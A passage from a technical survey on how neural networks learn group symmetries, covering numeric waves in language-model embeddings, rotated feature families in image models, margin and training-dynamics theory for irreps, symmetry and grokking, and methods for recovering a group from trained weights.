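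In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings. The same periods appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, so a network can show these waves without having learned any arithmetic.

A linear classifier may be unable to tell even numbers from odd ones, even when their embeddings contain a clear wave of period 2. Suppose the embedding of n is a single number, equal to n if n is even and n + 2 if n is odd. The sequence runs 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9 and so on. Its regular alternation produces the wave, but the even and odd numbers are so mixed that no threshold separates them. Fu and colleagues proved in general that a wave of period T is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear classifier to read off the remainder after division by T.

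One experiment compared networks of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same ten billion tokens. A classifier tried to read a number's last digit from each network's embeddings, and was scored on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 85 with a transformer's embeddings. With those of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, it scored close to 0, even though they had a stronger wave of period 10.

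Fu and colleagues separated the two properties further by changing the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the transformer's score fell to about 0. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer fit the surrounding words, the score was 29. The frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce the waves, but usable information about digits also requires the contexts in which the numbers appear.

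The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add six-digit numbers in different bases. They could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings of the base-10 network, and remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from those of the base-15 network. For base 16 they did no better than chance, perhaps because 16 is not a product of smaller numbers that share no common factor.

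### Calendar arithmetic in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers a question like "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The circle of months suggests a different method, which is to rotate August halfway around the year.

The evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Copying from month questions into addition problems gave the expected sum, or sometimes the sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The copied state also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March.

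The model can find the right sum and still give the wrong month. For month questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases.

Most of the addition took place in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Silencing them lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while silencing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. No group has a period of 7, 12 or 24.

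Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months in this model at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. This can be reconciled with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the month's token in early layers. If the circle only identifies the month, moving August's point to September would make later layers use 9 instead of 8 in the sum, and the answer would change as it did in those experiments.

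The two teams did not study exactly the same models, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B. They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Even so, this one model is enough to show that a circle of twelve months does not imply addition modulo 12, the way small networks trained on modular addition do it. The circle reflects the seasons in the training text, but the model adds using periods that suit decimal numbers.

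### Rotated copies in image models

Image models show the other typical imprint, orbits of copies. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, and found families of neurons that detect the same feature in different orientations. For instance, each curve detector responds to curves facing one direction, and together the detectors cover all directions. Neurons in other families detect scaled, mirrored or recoloured versions of one feature.

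InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. The architecture therefore provides copies of each detector at different positions but not at different orientations, so the network must have learned the rotated copies.

The connections between such families also have a symmetry. An early curve detector tends to excite later detectors with a similar orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one, and the weight depends mainly on the angle between the two. If each layer had eight detectors spaced 45 degrees apart, the 64 weights between them would form an 8 × 8 table. If the weights depended only on the relative angle, the table would be circulant, with eight free numbers. If clockwise and anticlockwise differences also had equal weights, five numbers would remain, one each for 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees.

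A later layer can combine the members of a family into an invariant detector. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes separate neurons in InceptionV1 for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

Finding such families by inspection is slow and reveals little about how symmetric the whole network is. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured the behaviour of hundreds of trained image models directly. Their method calculates how quickly a model's output departs from perfect equivariance as one begins to shift, rotate or otherwise transform the image. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, regardless of architecture. After training, some transformers were more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, even though convolution is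 meant to guarantee this symmetry. Gruver and colleagues traced many of the failures to aliasing, in which a layer produces detail too fine for its grid of pixels to represent.

These measurements cover only the function a model computes, so we can't tell from them whether it relies on rotated copies. The cause of the rotated copies of detectors in InceptionV1 is also unclear. They could come from a rough symmetry of the data, since photographs contain curves at many angles, or from a symmetry of the task, since a tilted dog is still a dog. To separate these explanations, one could train the same architecture on the same photographs with labels that depend on orientation, and check whether the rotated copies still appear.

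## How training arrives at symmetric weights

The training loss depends only on how well a network's answers match its training examples, and a network can match them without any symmetric structure. A network can use waves to add modulo p, but as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* points out, this doesn't mean training must find them.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed a network that adds correctly using a lookup table. Its neurons square their total input, and two of them handle the pair (3, 5). Both have weight 1 for a left input of 3. For a right input of 5, one has weight 1 and the other −1. All their other input weights are zero.

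These neurons output 4 and 0 for the input (3, 5), 1 and 1 for (3, 6), and 0 and 0 for (2, 6). Their difference is 4 for (3, 5) and 0 for every other pair, so the output layer can use it to raise the score of 8 for that pair alone. Repeating this for every pair takes 2p² neurons, or 25,538 for p = 113. Each weight vector has a single nonzero entry, so it contains all frequencies at equal strength. A smaller table that covers only the training pairs fits those pairs just as well, but gives all answers the same score on every other pair.

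### The margin of waves and tables

Morwani and colleagues compare networks by their margin. This is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score, for the input pair where that amount is smallest. Larger weights enlarge every score, so the comparison makes sense only for a fixed total weight. To measure the total, they take the length of each neuron's weight vector, including its output weights, and add up the cubes of these lengths. With a total of 1, the largest possible margin is

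√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

They proved that for an odd prime p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input, the weights must be waves to achieve this margin. Every neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The lookup table, with its weights balanced as well as possible, has a margin of 2/(3√3 · p²).

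| Modulus | Margin, lookup table | Margin, waves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0079 | 0.0171 | 2.2 |
| 71 | 0.000076 | 0.00046 | 6.0 |
| 113 | 0.000030 | 0.00023 | 7.6 |

The advantage of wave neurons over table neurons grows roughly as √(p/2), because each wave neuron contributes to many pairs at once, while each table neuron contributes to only one.

The proof also shows why mixing frequencies is wasteful. Averaged over all pairs, a neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

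Σₖ Lₖ · Rₖ · Uₖ · cos δₖ.

Here Lₖ, Rₖ and Uₖ are the strengths of the frequency-k wave in the neuron's left input, right input and output weights, and δₖ is the output phase minus the two input phases. Shifting an input of the complete table only shifts the answers. This symmetry of the task makes products of different frequencies average to zero, which separates the frequencies from one another.

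Each remaining term is a product of three strengths, while the length of the weight vector depends on their squares, so for a fixed length the sum is larger when the weight is concentrated at one frequency. If all three strengths are 1 at a single frequency, the sum is 1. If the neuron splits its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the sum is 0.71.

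Wei and colleagues proved that if the loss includes a penalty on the total weight, the margin of the network with the lowest loss approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network, but Morwani and colleagues came close in practice. They trained a network of 500 neurons with squared activations on addition modulo 71, with a penalty on the same measure of total weight. The network approached the predicted margin, with almost exactly one frequency per neuron. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, which penalises squares instead of cubes, the main frequency accounted for about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's power.

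They proved a similar result for groups whose irreps all have real matrices, under a condition on the characters that holds for permutations of up to five objects. Each neuron carries a single irrep, and every irrep except the trivial one appears. For five objects, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons, and their experiment used 2,000. Chughtai and colleagues' main network had only 128 ReLU neurons, which may be one reason it used just two irreps.

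### Gradient descent on the complete table

He and colleagues studied how the weights change during gradient descent, for any finite group. Their network has squared neurons with separate left and right input tables, and it trains on the complete composition table. Each neuron's three weight vectors start in random directions with length 1 and keep that length. A small factor, fixed at first, multiplies each neuron's output, so all answers start with nearly equal probability. In a later stage, the researchers freeze the vectors and train only these factors.

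While the scores are this small, the loss is approximately linear in them. The neurons then hardly influence one another, and each one increases its own value of

Σ d · tr(Û* R̂ L̂).

The sum runs over the nontrivial irreps, and d is the size of the irrep's matrices. L̂, R̂ and Û are the d × d Fourier coefficients of the neuron's left, right and output weights, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. For a commutative group, this is the same sum of triple products as in the margin argument.

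He and colleagues proved that from almost every random start, a neuron trained on this approximate loss ends up with a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep. The gradient also vanishes at other settings of the weights, but these either have an uphill direction that training almost always finds from a random start, or can be reached only from a negligible set of starting points.

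The three remaining coefficients have rank one, meaning that two vectors determine each matrix. A real 4 × 4 coefficient then has seven free numbers instead of 16. The coefficients are also aligned, because each vector appears in two of the three. For an irrep with real matrices, the weights are proportional to

l(a) = xᵀρ(a)y, r(b) = yᵀρ(b)z, u(c) = xᵀρ(c)z.

To find l(a), we apply ρ(a) to the vector y and measure the result along x.

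These weights show how squared neurons can multiply matrices without computing each entry separately. The square of l(a) + r(b) contains the product

l(a)r(b) = xᵀρ(a)(yyᵀ)ρ(b)z.

If the vectors y of many neurons point evenly in all directions, the matrices yyᵀ add up to a multiple of the identity, leaving xᵀρ(ab)z. Multiplying this by u(c) and averaging over x and z gives a multiple of the character of abc⁻¹, which is the score that Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

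The corner positions that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks also have the form xᵀρ(a)y, where y is one corner of a small point set. In the theorem of He and colleagues, y can point in any direction, so something else, perhaps the ReLU, must cause the coset structure in the ReLU networks.

In an experiment with a non-commutative group of 21 elements, the network reached perfect accuracy, and its coefficients became aligned and approached rank one. The theorem does not guarantee perfect accuracy, because it describes single neurons, not how they are distributed. He et al. proved that the neurons together give the right answers, but their proof covers only commutative groups whose only real irrep is the trivial one.

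The approximate loss is another limitation. He and colleagues proved that training on it stays close to training on the true loss for any fixed time if the output factors are small enough, but this does not cover the limit of infinite time, which the theorem concerns. Ordinary training also changes the directions and sizes of the weights together instead of in two stages.

### Which irrep a neuron ends up with

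For commutative groups, He and colleagues also analysed how one irrep displaces the others. Suppose that a neuron's phases are already aligned and that each irrep is as strong in the neuron's input weights as in its output weights. If two irreps have strengths α₁ and α₂, the ratio α₁/α₂ grows at a relative rate proportional to α₁ − α₂. Any lead therefore widens, and the irrep that starts out strongest ends up as the only one. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights determine the winner.

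The proof assumes aligned phases, and a separate proof that phases align assumes that only one irrep is present. In real training, the phases align while the irreps compete, so an irrep that starts slightly weaker but with better-aligned phases might still come to dominate. This fits the networks for modular addition that He and colleagues studied, where the dominant frequency tended to have both a stronger start and better-aligned phases.

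The theorem about the strongest irrep does not cover non-commutative groups, but starting strength seems to matter there too. For permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that large irreps win more often than small ones, even though a neuron with a small irrep can reach a higher value of the sum of triple products. They attribute this to the random starting numbers. An irrep of size d × d accounts for d² of them, which typically gives a large irrep a stronger start.

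### Learning one irrep after another

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that start with weights close to zero and are trained to compose a sequence of k group elements. Each neuron sums one weight per element and applies a polynomial of degree k to the sum. The neurons stay small for a long time while they align with an irrep. A few of them then grow quickly, the loss drops, and the remaining neurons begin to align with another irrep.

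Under some conditions on the inputs, Marchetti and colleagues proved that the next irrep to emerge is the remaining one with the largest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (C · d)^((k−1)/2).

Here x̂(ρ) is the irrep's coefficient in the pattern that encodes the group elements, and ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the most by which this matrix can stretch a vector. C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one. With one-hot inputs the numerator is always 1, so small irreps come first. For permutations of five objects, the values are:

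| Irrep | Two elements | Six elements |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.41 | 0.011 |

Chughtai and colleagues could not establish a clear order by size in their experiments. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is because the differences are small for sequences of two elements and become pronounced only in longer ones. When the inputs are one-hot, the formula does not rank irreps of equal size. For addition modulo an odd prime, all the nontrivial frequencies tie, which is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the key frequencies varied between random seeds.

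The preference for small irreps need not contradict the experiment on permutations of four objects. Marchetti and colleagues predict which irrep a network learns first, whereas He and colleagues counted how many neurons end up with each irrep. The two networks also start differently, one with very small weights and the other with weights of length 1. However, Marchetti and colleagues assume that neurons keep their irrep while they grow, which they checked in experiments but did not prove.

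Networks with one hidden layer become impractical for long sequences. For a cyclic group of ten elements, Marchetti and colleagues' construction needs 30 neurons to compose two elements exactly and 1,120 to compose six. A recurrent network can compose the elements one at a time, with a width that does not depend on the length of the sequence. Its hidden layer mixes only neurons that share an irrep. Marchetti and colleagues constructed such a network by hand, and a trained one showed a similar structure, but they did not prove that gradient descent finds it.

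### From part of the table to the whole

These theories cover training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. The data in a partial table are only approximately symmetric, and He and colleagues leave grokking as an open problem.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, propose that networks generalise because they acquire the symmetries of the task. Their main example is a one-layer transformer that trains on 30 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with weight decay. To measure violations of commutativity, they compare the probabilities p(c) that the network gives to the answers for (a, b) with the probabilities q(c) for (b, a):

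violation = ½ Σ꜀ (p(c) − q(c)) · ln(p(c)/q(c)).

This is zero if the probabilities are identical. With two possible answers, it is 0.44 between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and 1.76 between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

The measure for associativity uses the rule (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). If the inner sums are correct, it compares the network's answers for the pairs (x + y, z) and (x, y + z). On a clock with x = 9, y = 1 and z = 4, the pairs are (10, 4) and (9, 5). Associativity thus corresponds to the task symmetry of moving an amount from one input to the other, which preserves the sum.

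Hwang and Park describe three stages. The network first memorises the training pairs. The violations then fall, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises to 100 per cent. Finally, the embeddings settle into a few dimensions, where they form circles.

They saw a similar sequence in other modular operations, in predicting distances between points of a graph, and in comparing people by attributes such as age and height. For the last two tasks, they measured whether distances add up along a shortest path and whether comparisons are transitive. These are consistency rules that connect several answers, not task symmetries that transform a single input.

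Hwang and Park then trained 20 networks per task and recorded the violation and the accuracy at various points in training. A rough threshold in the violation separated the networks that had reached perfect accuracy from the rest.

### Symmetry as a cause of generalisation

The threshold is weak evidence that symmetry causes generalisation, because low violation on all pairs nearly implies correct answers. Modulo 113, each sum has 113 pairs. If associativity holds exactly, the network must give the same answer to all of them. About 34 of these pairs are in the training set, so a network that has fitted the training set must also answer the other 79 correctly. Conversely, a network that answers every pair correctly and with full confidence has no violations.

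Commutativity is much less powerful. If the training set contains a share s of the ordered pairs, the network has seen neither (a, b) nor (b, a) in about (1 − s)² of all cases. Fitting the training set and respecting commutativity therefore guarantees the right answer for a share of only about

1 − (1 − s)².

| What the network respects | Right answers with 30% of pairs seen | Right answers with 80% of pairs seen |
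|---|---|---|
| Only the training pairs | 30% | 80% |
| Commutativity as well | 51% | 96% |
| Associativity as well | 100% | 100% |

With s = 0.3, commutativity raises accuracy from 0.30 to 0.51, which is far from full generalisation. Nearly all of the generalisation must come from associativity, which is almost equivalent to the task itself.

It would be more informative if violations fell before accuracy rose, but that order alone would not show that the fall caused the rise. Violations change gradually, while accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes a right one, so violations could start to change earlier without being the cause. The loss on unseen pairs also changes gradually, so it is a more natural measure to compare with violations.

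The causal claim therefore rests on the experiments in which Hwang and Park intervened in training. When they added the violations to the loss as a penalty, the networks reached perfect accuracy in fewer steps. The penalty helped more than terms that favour low-dimensional or smooth embeddings, and more than GrokFast, which amplifies slowly changing gradients. The speed-up persisted across a broad range of starting weights and output scales. It was up to 100-fold in a two-layer network trained without weight decay on 80 per cent of the pairs.

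These interventions are good evidence that pressure towards the symmetry is enough to bring generalisation forward, but weaker evidence that ordinary training generalises for the same reason. Once a network has memorised the training pairs, it has few violations of the symmetry left to correct among them, so a penalty has to act mostly through pairs outside the training set. If (10, 4) is in the training set and (9, 5) is not, making the two answers agree effectively supplies the missing label, and any method that supplied correct labels would speed up generalisation.

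Penalising only violations of commutativity would be a cleaner test, because that penalty supplies far fewer labels. If accuracy rose well beyond the share in the table much earlier than usual, the penalty must have helped the network find the rest of the rule. Penalising violations of a symmetry the task doesn't have would be a useful control for the effects of adding any penalty.

Symmetric answers also do not explain the shape of the weights. A complete lookup table gives perfectly symmetric answers, but its weights contain no dominant waves. Hwang and Park offer a proof that the embeddings must lie on a circle or a helix that closes on itself, but the proof assumes that the numbers already lie on a continuous closed loop that forms a commutative group. For symmetric answers to lead to circles, training must also be more likely to produce some symmetric networks than others.

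### Weight norm and circuit efficiency

Hwang and Park contrast their proposal with two explanations of grokking that rely on the size of the weights. According to Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, networks that generalise have weights whose overall size, or norm, falls within a certain range. A network that starts above this range memorises its examples before weight decay slowly brings it into the range. This can explain why generalisation comes late and why the delay depends on the scale of the starting weights. But it cannot explain why waves appear, because replacing a wave with a random vector of the same length leaves the norm unchanged.

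Varma and colleagues instead compare a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, with a generalising circuit, which produces equally high scores with smaller weights. In their account, weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit because its weights are smaller. This explains why a network would abandon a solution that already fits the training data, but not what the generalising circuit looks like, which depends on the task and the architecture.

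The margin calculation of Morwani and colleagues fills this gap for squared neurons. A lookup table for only N training pairs has a margin of 2/(3√3 · N) on those pairs. Modulo 113, the waves have a larger margin once N exceeds about 1,680, or 13 per cent of all pairs. With fewer pairs, memorising them is more efficient. The true threshold may be higher, since some other memorising network could be more efficient than this table. Efficiency can therefore explain the shape of the weights, but only together with the symmetry of the task, which makes waves efficient.

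Weight decay is not always necessary. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation when they trained their transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs. But Hwang and Park's two-layer network, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, reached perfect accuracy with neither weight decay nor the symmetry penalty. Theirs was a much easier case, in which memorising the training pairs and applying commutativity would be enough to get 96 per cent of all pairs right.

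That result also does not rule out an explanation based on efficiency. Morwani and colleagues cite a theorem by Lyu and Li that applies to networks like theirs even without a penalty on the weights. Once the loss is low enough, further training turns the weights towards a stationary point of the margin problem, though not necessarily the best one.

Hwang and Park conclude that weight decay mainly simplifies the embeddings after the network has generalised. They base this partly on the late appearance of the circles, but circles can exist well before they are visible in a plot of the main directions, because they are hard to see while the embeddings still vary strongly in many other directions. Nanda and colleagues tracked the key frequencies directly and found that the waves formed before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and that weight decay removed the memorised answers later.

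## Recovering an unknown symmetry from a trained network

In almost all the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the group before they looked for it in the weights. Several procedures exist for inferring an unknown group from a trained network, but they all rely on some prior information, such as which inputs are equivalent or what kind of transformation to expect.

### Reading the multiplication table from the weights

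The multiplication table of a finite group describes the group completely. In *Bispectral Neural Networks* (2022), Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues recovered the tables of small commutative groups from trained weights. Marchetti and colleagues proved that an invariant network's weights must take the form of irreps, and extended the method to non-commutative groups.

The method needs a network in which each neuron carries a different irrep. Each group element g then has a list W(g) of its weights, one per neuron. Because ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh) for every irrep, multiplying W(g) and W(h) entry by entry gives the list for gh. To fill in the group's multiplication table, we multiply W(g) and W(h), find the list W(l) closest to the result, and enter l as the product of g and h.

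Take the three-hour clock, with neurons of frequency 0, 1 and 2, and let ω be the complex number with size 1 and an angle of 120 degrees. The lists are

W(0) = (1, 1, 1), W(1) = (1, ω, ω²), W(2) = (1, ω², ω).

Multiplying W(1) by itself gives (1, ω², ω⁴). Since ω³ = 1, this equals W(2), so 1 + 1 = 2. W(1) times W(2) is (1, 1, 1), so 1 + 2 = 0, and W(2) times itself is W(1), so 2 + 2 = 1. Multiplying by W(0) changes nothing, which completes the table.

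Trained weights are never exact. Suppose the angles in W(1) are 0, 130 and 245 degrees instead of 0, 120 and 240, and those in W(2) are 0, 235 and 125 degrees instead of 0, 240 and 120. The product of W(1) with itself is still much closer to W(2) than to the other lists:

| Weights | Distance to W(0) | Distance to W(1) | Distance to W(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |
| With errors | 2.37 | 2.48 | 0.44 |

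Sanborn and colleagues' original version multiplies the weight vectors of two neurons instead of the lists of two elements. This works because the irreps of a finite commutative group combine in the same way as its elements. For example, the wave of frequency 1 times itself is the wave of frequency 2. Marchetti and colleagues multiply the lists of two elements, which also works when the weights are matrices, but they have to fix every neuron's weight for the identity element at 1, or at the identity matrix. Otherwise each weight contains an extra factor A, which appears twice in the product of two weights but only once in the weight that the product should match.

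For a non-commutative group, the weights are inverse matrices, so the procedure returns hg instead of gh. This does not affect which group it finds, because relabelling every element as its inverse turns one multiplication table into the other.

### What the network receives

Sanborn and colleagues trained their networks on 100 random lists of eight numbers and all the transformed versions of each list. The labels showed which lists belonged to the same orbit, but not which transformation connected them. One part of the loss drew together the outputs for lists in the same orbit. The other required the first layer to keep enough information to reconstruct the input, since otherwise the network could satisfy the first part by giving every input the same output.

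They tested all three commutative groups with eight elements: an eight-hour clock, a four-hour clock combined with an on-off switch, and three independent switches. These groups differ in how many elements give the identity when combined with themselves (two, four and eight, respectively). All three recovered tables were correct apart from the names of the elements. Marchetti and colleagues recovered the tables of the six-hour clock, the three switches and the six permutations of three objects.

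We can check whether the operation is commutative by checking whether the table is symmetric. But if the network is designed so that all its weights are single numbers, W(g)W(h) always equals W(h)W(g), so the table is symmetric whatever the group. To recover the noncommutative group of permutations of three objects, Marchetti and colleagues gave the network neurons of sizes 1, 1 and 2, matching the sizes of that group's irreps.

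Those sizes are enough to identify the group, because only two groups have six elements and only the non-commutative one has an irrep of size 2. The tests on groups with eight elements are stronger evidence for the method, because sizes alone can't distinguish the three commutative groups, which all have eight irreps of size 1.

### How much error the method tolerates

Marchetti and colleagues also added random noise to the training data, so the second input of each pair was only roughly a transformed version of the first. They trained 20 networks to see how often the table was correct. Most runs succeeded with noise up to about half the standard deviation of the inputs, but beyond a critical level the success rate quickly fell to zero.

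Their theorem gives conditions under which the table is certain to be correct. Besides the fixed weight for the identity, the lists of different elements must be nearly orthogonal. If the group has n elements, the squared length of each list should be n and the inner product of any two lists should be zero. Let L be the largest deviation from these values. The theorem requires L to be at most n/2, and a quantity called the unitarity defect to be less than

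√(1/2 − L/n) / (√(n + L) + 1).

When a network is only approximately invariant, transforming its input changes its output slightly. The defect is the largest distance between two weight settings whose outputs differ by at most that much, after we adjust each neuron by the unitary matrix that brings the two settings closest.

The limit on L keeps the lists of different elements apart. Their squared distance is at least 2n − 4L, which is positive only while L is below n/2. If L is zero, the formula allows the following defects:

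| Elements in the group | Allowed defect | Length of a neuron's weight vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 113 | 0.06 | 10.6 | 0.6% |

The conditions for the guarantee therefore become much stricter for large groups. They are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when they fail.

The need for labelled orbits is a greater obstacle in practice, as *Learning symmetries via weight-sharing with doubly stochastic tensors* (van der Linden, García-Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) points out, because someone must already know which inputs are equivalent. The method also needs enough irreps to tell all the elements apart. A transformer that adds modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies. A single frequency gives every number a different angle, but the closest are only 3.2 degrees apart, so small errors in the weights would produce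 wrong entries.

Sanborn and colleagues also trained networks on 16-pixel-wide patches of natural photographs. With shifted patches, the weights became two-dimensional waves, and with rotated patches they resembled disk harmonics, the corresponding waves on a disk. But they extracted multiplication tables only for the groups of eight elements.

### Testing a candidate group

If we have a candidate group, we can look for its irreps directly in the embeddings of an ordinary network. An independent researcher used this test on one-layer transformers in a study published in June 2026.

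Each column of an embedding table assigns one number to each of the n group elements, so the group Fourier transform can split it into one part for each irrep. The energy of an irrep is the sum of the squared entries in its part, over all columns. In a random table, a d-dimensional irrep accounts for d²/n of the total energy on average. We compare the trained network's shares with these values, then remove the parts from the embeddings one at a time and measure how much the loss rises.

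For addition modulo 113, each nonzero frequency accounts for two dimensions, so its expected share is 1.8 per cent. In the trained network, three frequencies held about 40, 29 and 25 per cent, or 94 per cent in total. Removing any one of them raised the loss by 9 to 17, while removing any other frequency raised it by at most 0.05. With only those three left, the network still answered 97 per cent of unseen pairs correctly.

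The same network had a nearly uniform spectrum earlier in training, when it had memorised the training pairs but could not yet answer new ones. One of the three frequencies found later already stood out slightly, at 2.4 times its expected share. The test can therefore help distinguish memorisation from a solution based on the group.

Recovering the symmetry does not establish how the network computes its answers. In this network, about 98 per cent of the variance in the scores depended only on a + b and the candidate answer, but the expected formula in terms of irreps explained only about 55 per cent. Most of the remainder consisted of a few waves at multiples of the frequencies the network already used.

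More than one group can also pass the test. Suppose a network places the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order at the corners of a square. If the symbols are the hours on a four-hour clock, all the energy is at frequency 1, which would have half the energy in a random table. The symbols could also stand for the four settings of two switches: off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. For that group, all the energy is in two of the four irreps, which together would also have half the energy in a random table. The square has both symmetries, so the embeddings fit both groups equally well.

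### Two groups with the same character table

The same researcher compared networks trained on the dihedral and dicyclic groups with 104 elements each, which have identical character tables. The dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. Each group has four irreps of size 1 and 25 of size 2. All of the dihedral group's irreps can be written with real matrices, but 13 of the dicyclic group's, called quaternionic irreps, need complex matrices even though their characters are real.

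Any consistent difference between the trained networks must therefore come from something the characters do not capture. The researcher trained 138 networks on each group and compared the weights in the 105 pairs that shared a random seed and had both generalised.

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that generalised, out of 138 | 129 | 112 |
| Median passes through the data before generalising | 18,500 | 37,700 |
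| Variance explained by matrices beyond characters | 0.063 | 0.038 |

The groups differed most clearly in how hard they were to learn. Of the 26 dicyclic networks that failed, 17 never got past memorisation. In 94 of the 105 dicyclic networks in this comparison, the energy concentrated in the quaternionic irreps no earlier than in the real ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that the quaternionic irreps slow down learning. In a preliminary run with transformers four times as wide, the two groups took about equally long to learn, but that run had only four seeds per group.

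The last row of the table shows how much better the full matrices explain the scores than the characters alone. In an earlier version of the study, with 27 pairs of networks, the researcher found no significant difference and argued that the sample was large enough. With 105 pairs, the difference was significant (p = 0.0019), and the dihedral group had the larger value in 70 of them. A smaller experiment with fully connected networks gave the same result. The researcher had predicted the opposite difference and could not explain this one.

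The study also bears on whether such networks use cosets. A simple classifier could often identify the product's coset from a network's activations. But on average it did no better than a classifier given only the irreps the network used, so the coset information added nothing beyond the irreps.

This result does not rule out an algorithm based on cosets. Wu and colleagues showed for permutation groups that a neuron can follow cosets while carrying a single irrep, and we would expect no extra coset information in that case. The study also tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The two groups differ most in their two-element subgroups: the dihedral group has 53 and the dicyclic group has one. Only one of the 53 is normal, so the test left out the other 52.

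### Searching for continuous symmetries

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, search for symmetries without a list of candidate groups. Their method applies to continuous transformations, such as rotations by any angle. A small step changes the input x to approximately x + t·Hx, where t is the step size and H is a matrix called the generator. Once we know H, we can build the full transformation from many small steps.

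If the network's output F is invariant, a small step must leave it unchanged, so

Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · Hᵢⱼ · xⱼ = 0

for every input x. The derivatives come from the trained network and the inputs from the data, which leaves the entries of H as the only unknowns. Each data point gives one linear equation.

For example, suppose a network has learned F = x₁² + x₂². Its derivatives are 2x₁ and 2x₂. The input (1, 0) gives H₁₁ = 0, the input (0, 1) gives H₂₂ = 0, and (1, 1) then gives H₁₂ + H₂₁ = 0. Apart from a constant factor, the only solution is the matrix H with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which generates rotations.

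The equations never hold exactly for a real network. Moskalev and colleagues collect them in a matrix with one row for each data point and find its smallest singular values, which measure how nearly the equations can be satisfied. The corresponding singular vectors are the generators. A singular value close to zero means the network is almost invariant under the transformations its singular vector generates.

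The first test of the method used an ordinary fully connected network that had learned a function of two vectors in five dimensions. Rotating both vectors together leaves the function unchanged. The method recovered generators of these rotations accurately, even when the network was trained on few examples. Training on more examples made the network closer to invariant.

The method also found the rotation symmetry in an untrained network with that symmetry built into its architecture, so this search too needs the untrained network as a control.

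An unrestricted search is impractical for images, because for 28 × 28 pixels the generator H would have 614,656 entries. Moskalev and colleagues considered only linear transformations of the image plane, such as rotation, scaling and shearing, which need four numbers. They found the rotation symmetry in networks trained to recognise rotated handwritten digits. The generator from a two-layer network also contained some scaling and shearing. A six-layer network with four times as many parameters gave a generator closer to a pure rotation, but neither network was fully invariant.

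More accurate networks tended to be closer to invariant, with a correlation of −0.49 between accuracy and the error in invariance. But some networks with different degrees of symmetry were equally accurate. In a seven-layer network, the last two layers showed almost the same symmetry under three training schemes, while the symmetry of the earlier layers depended on the scheme.

LieGG cannot find the symmetries central to modular addition, because neither swapping two inputs nor replacing one symbol with another can be done in arbitrarily small steps. It can also return false solutions. For example, if a pixel is black in every image, its value is always zero, so the equations do not constrain the entries of H that multiply it.

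### Later search methods

*LieGG* describes every transformation by a matrix, so it can only find linear ones. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) extends the search to nonlinear transformations and determines how many independent generators there are. The user has to supply a library of functions to build the generators from. *LieAugmenter* (2025) notes that this approach scales poorly and cannot find discrete symmetries.

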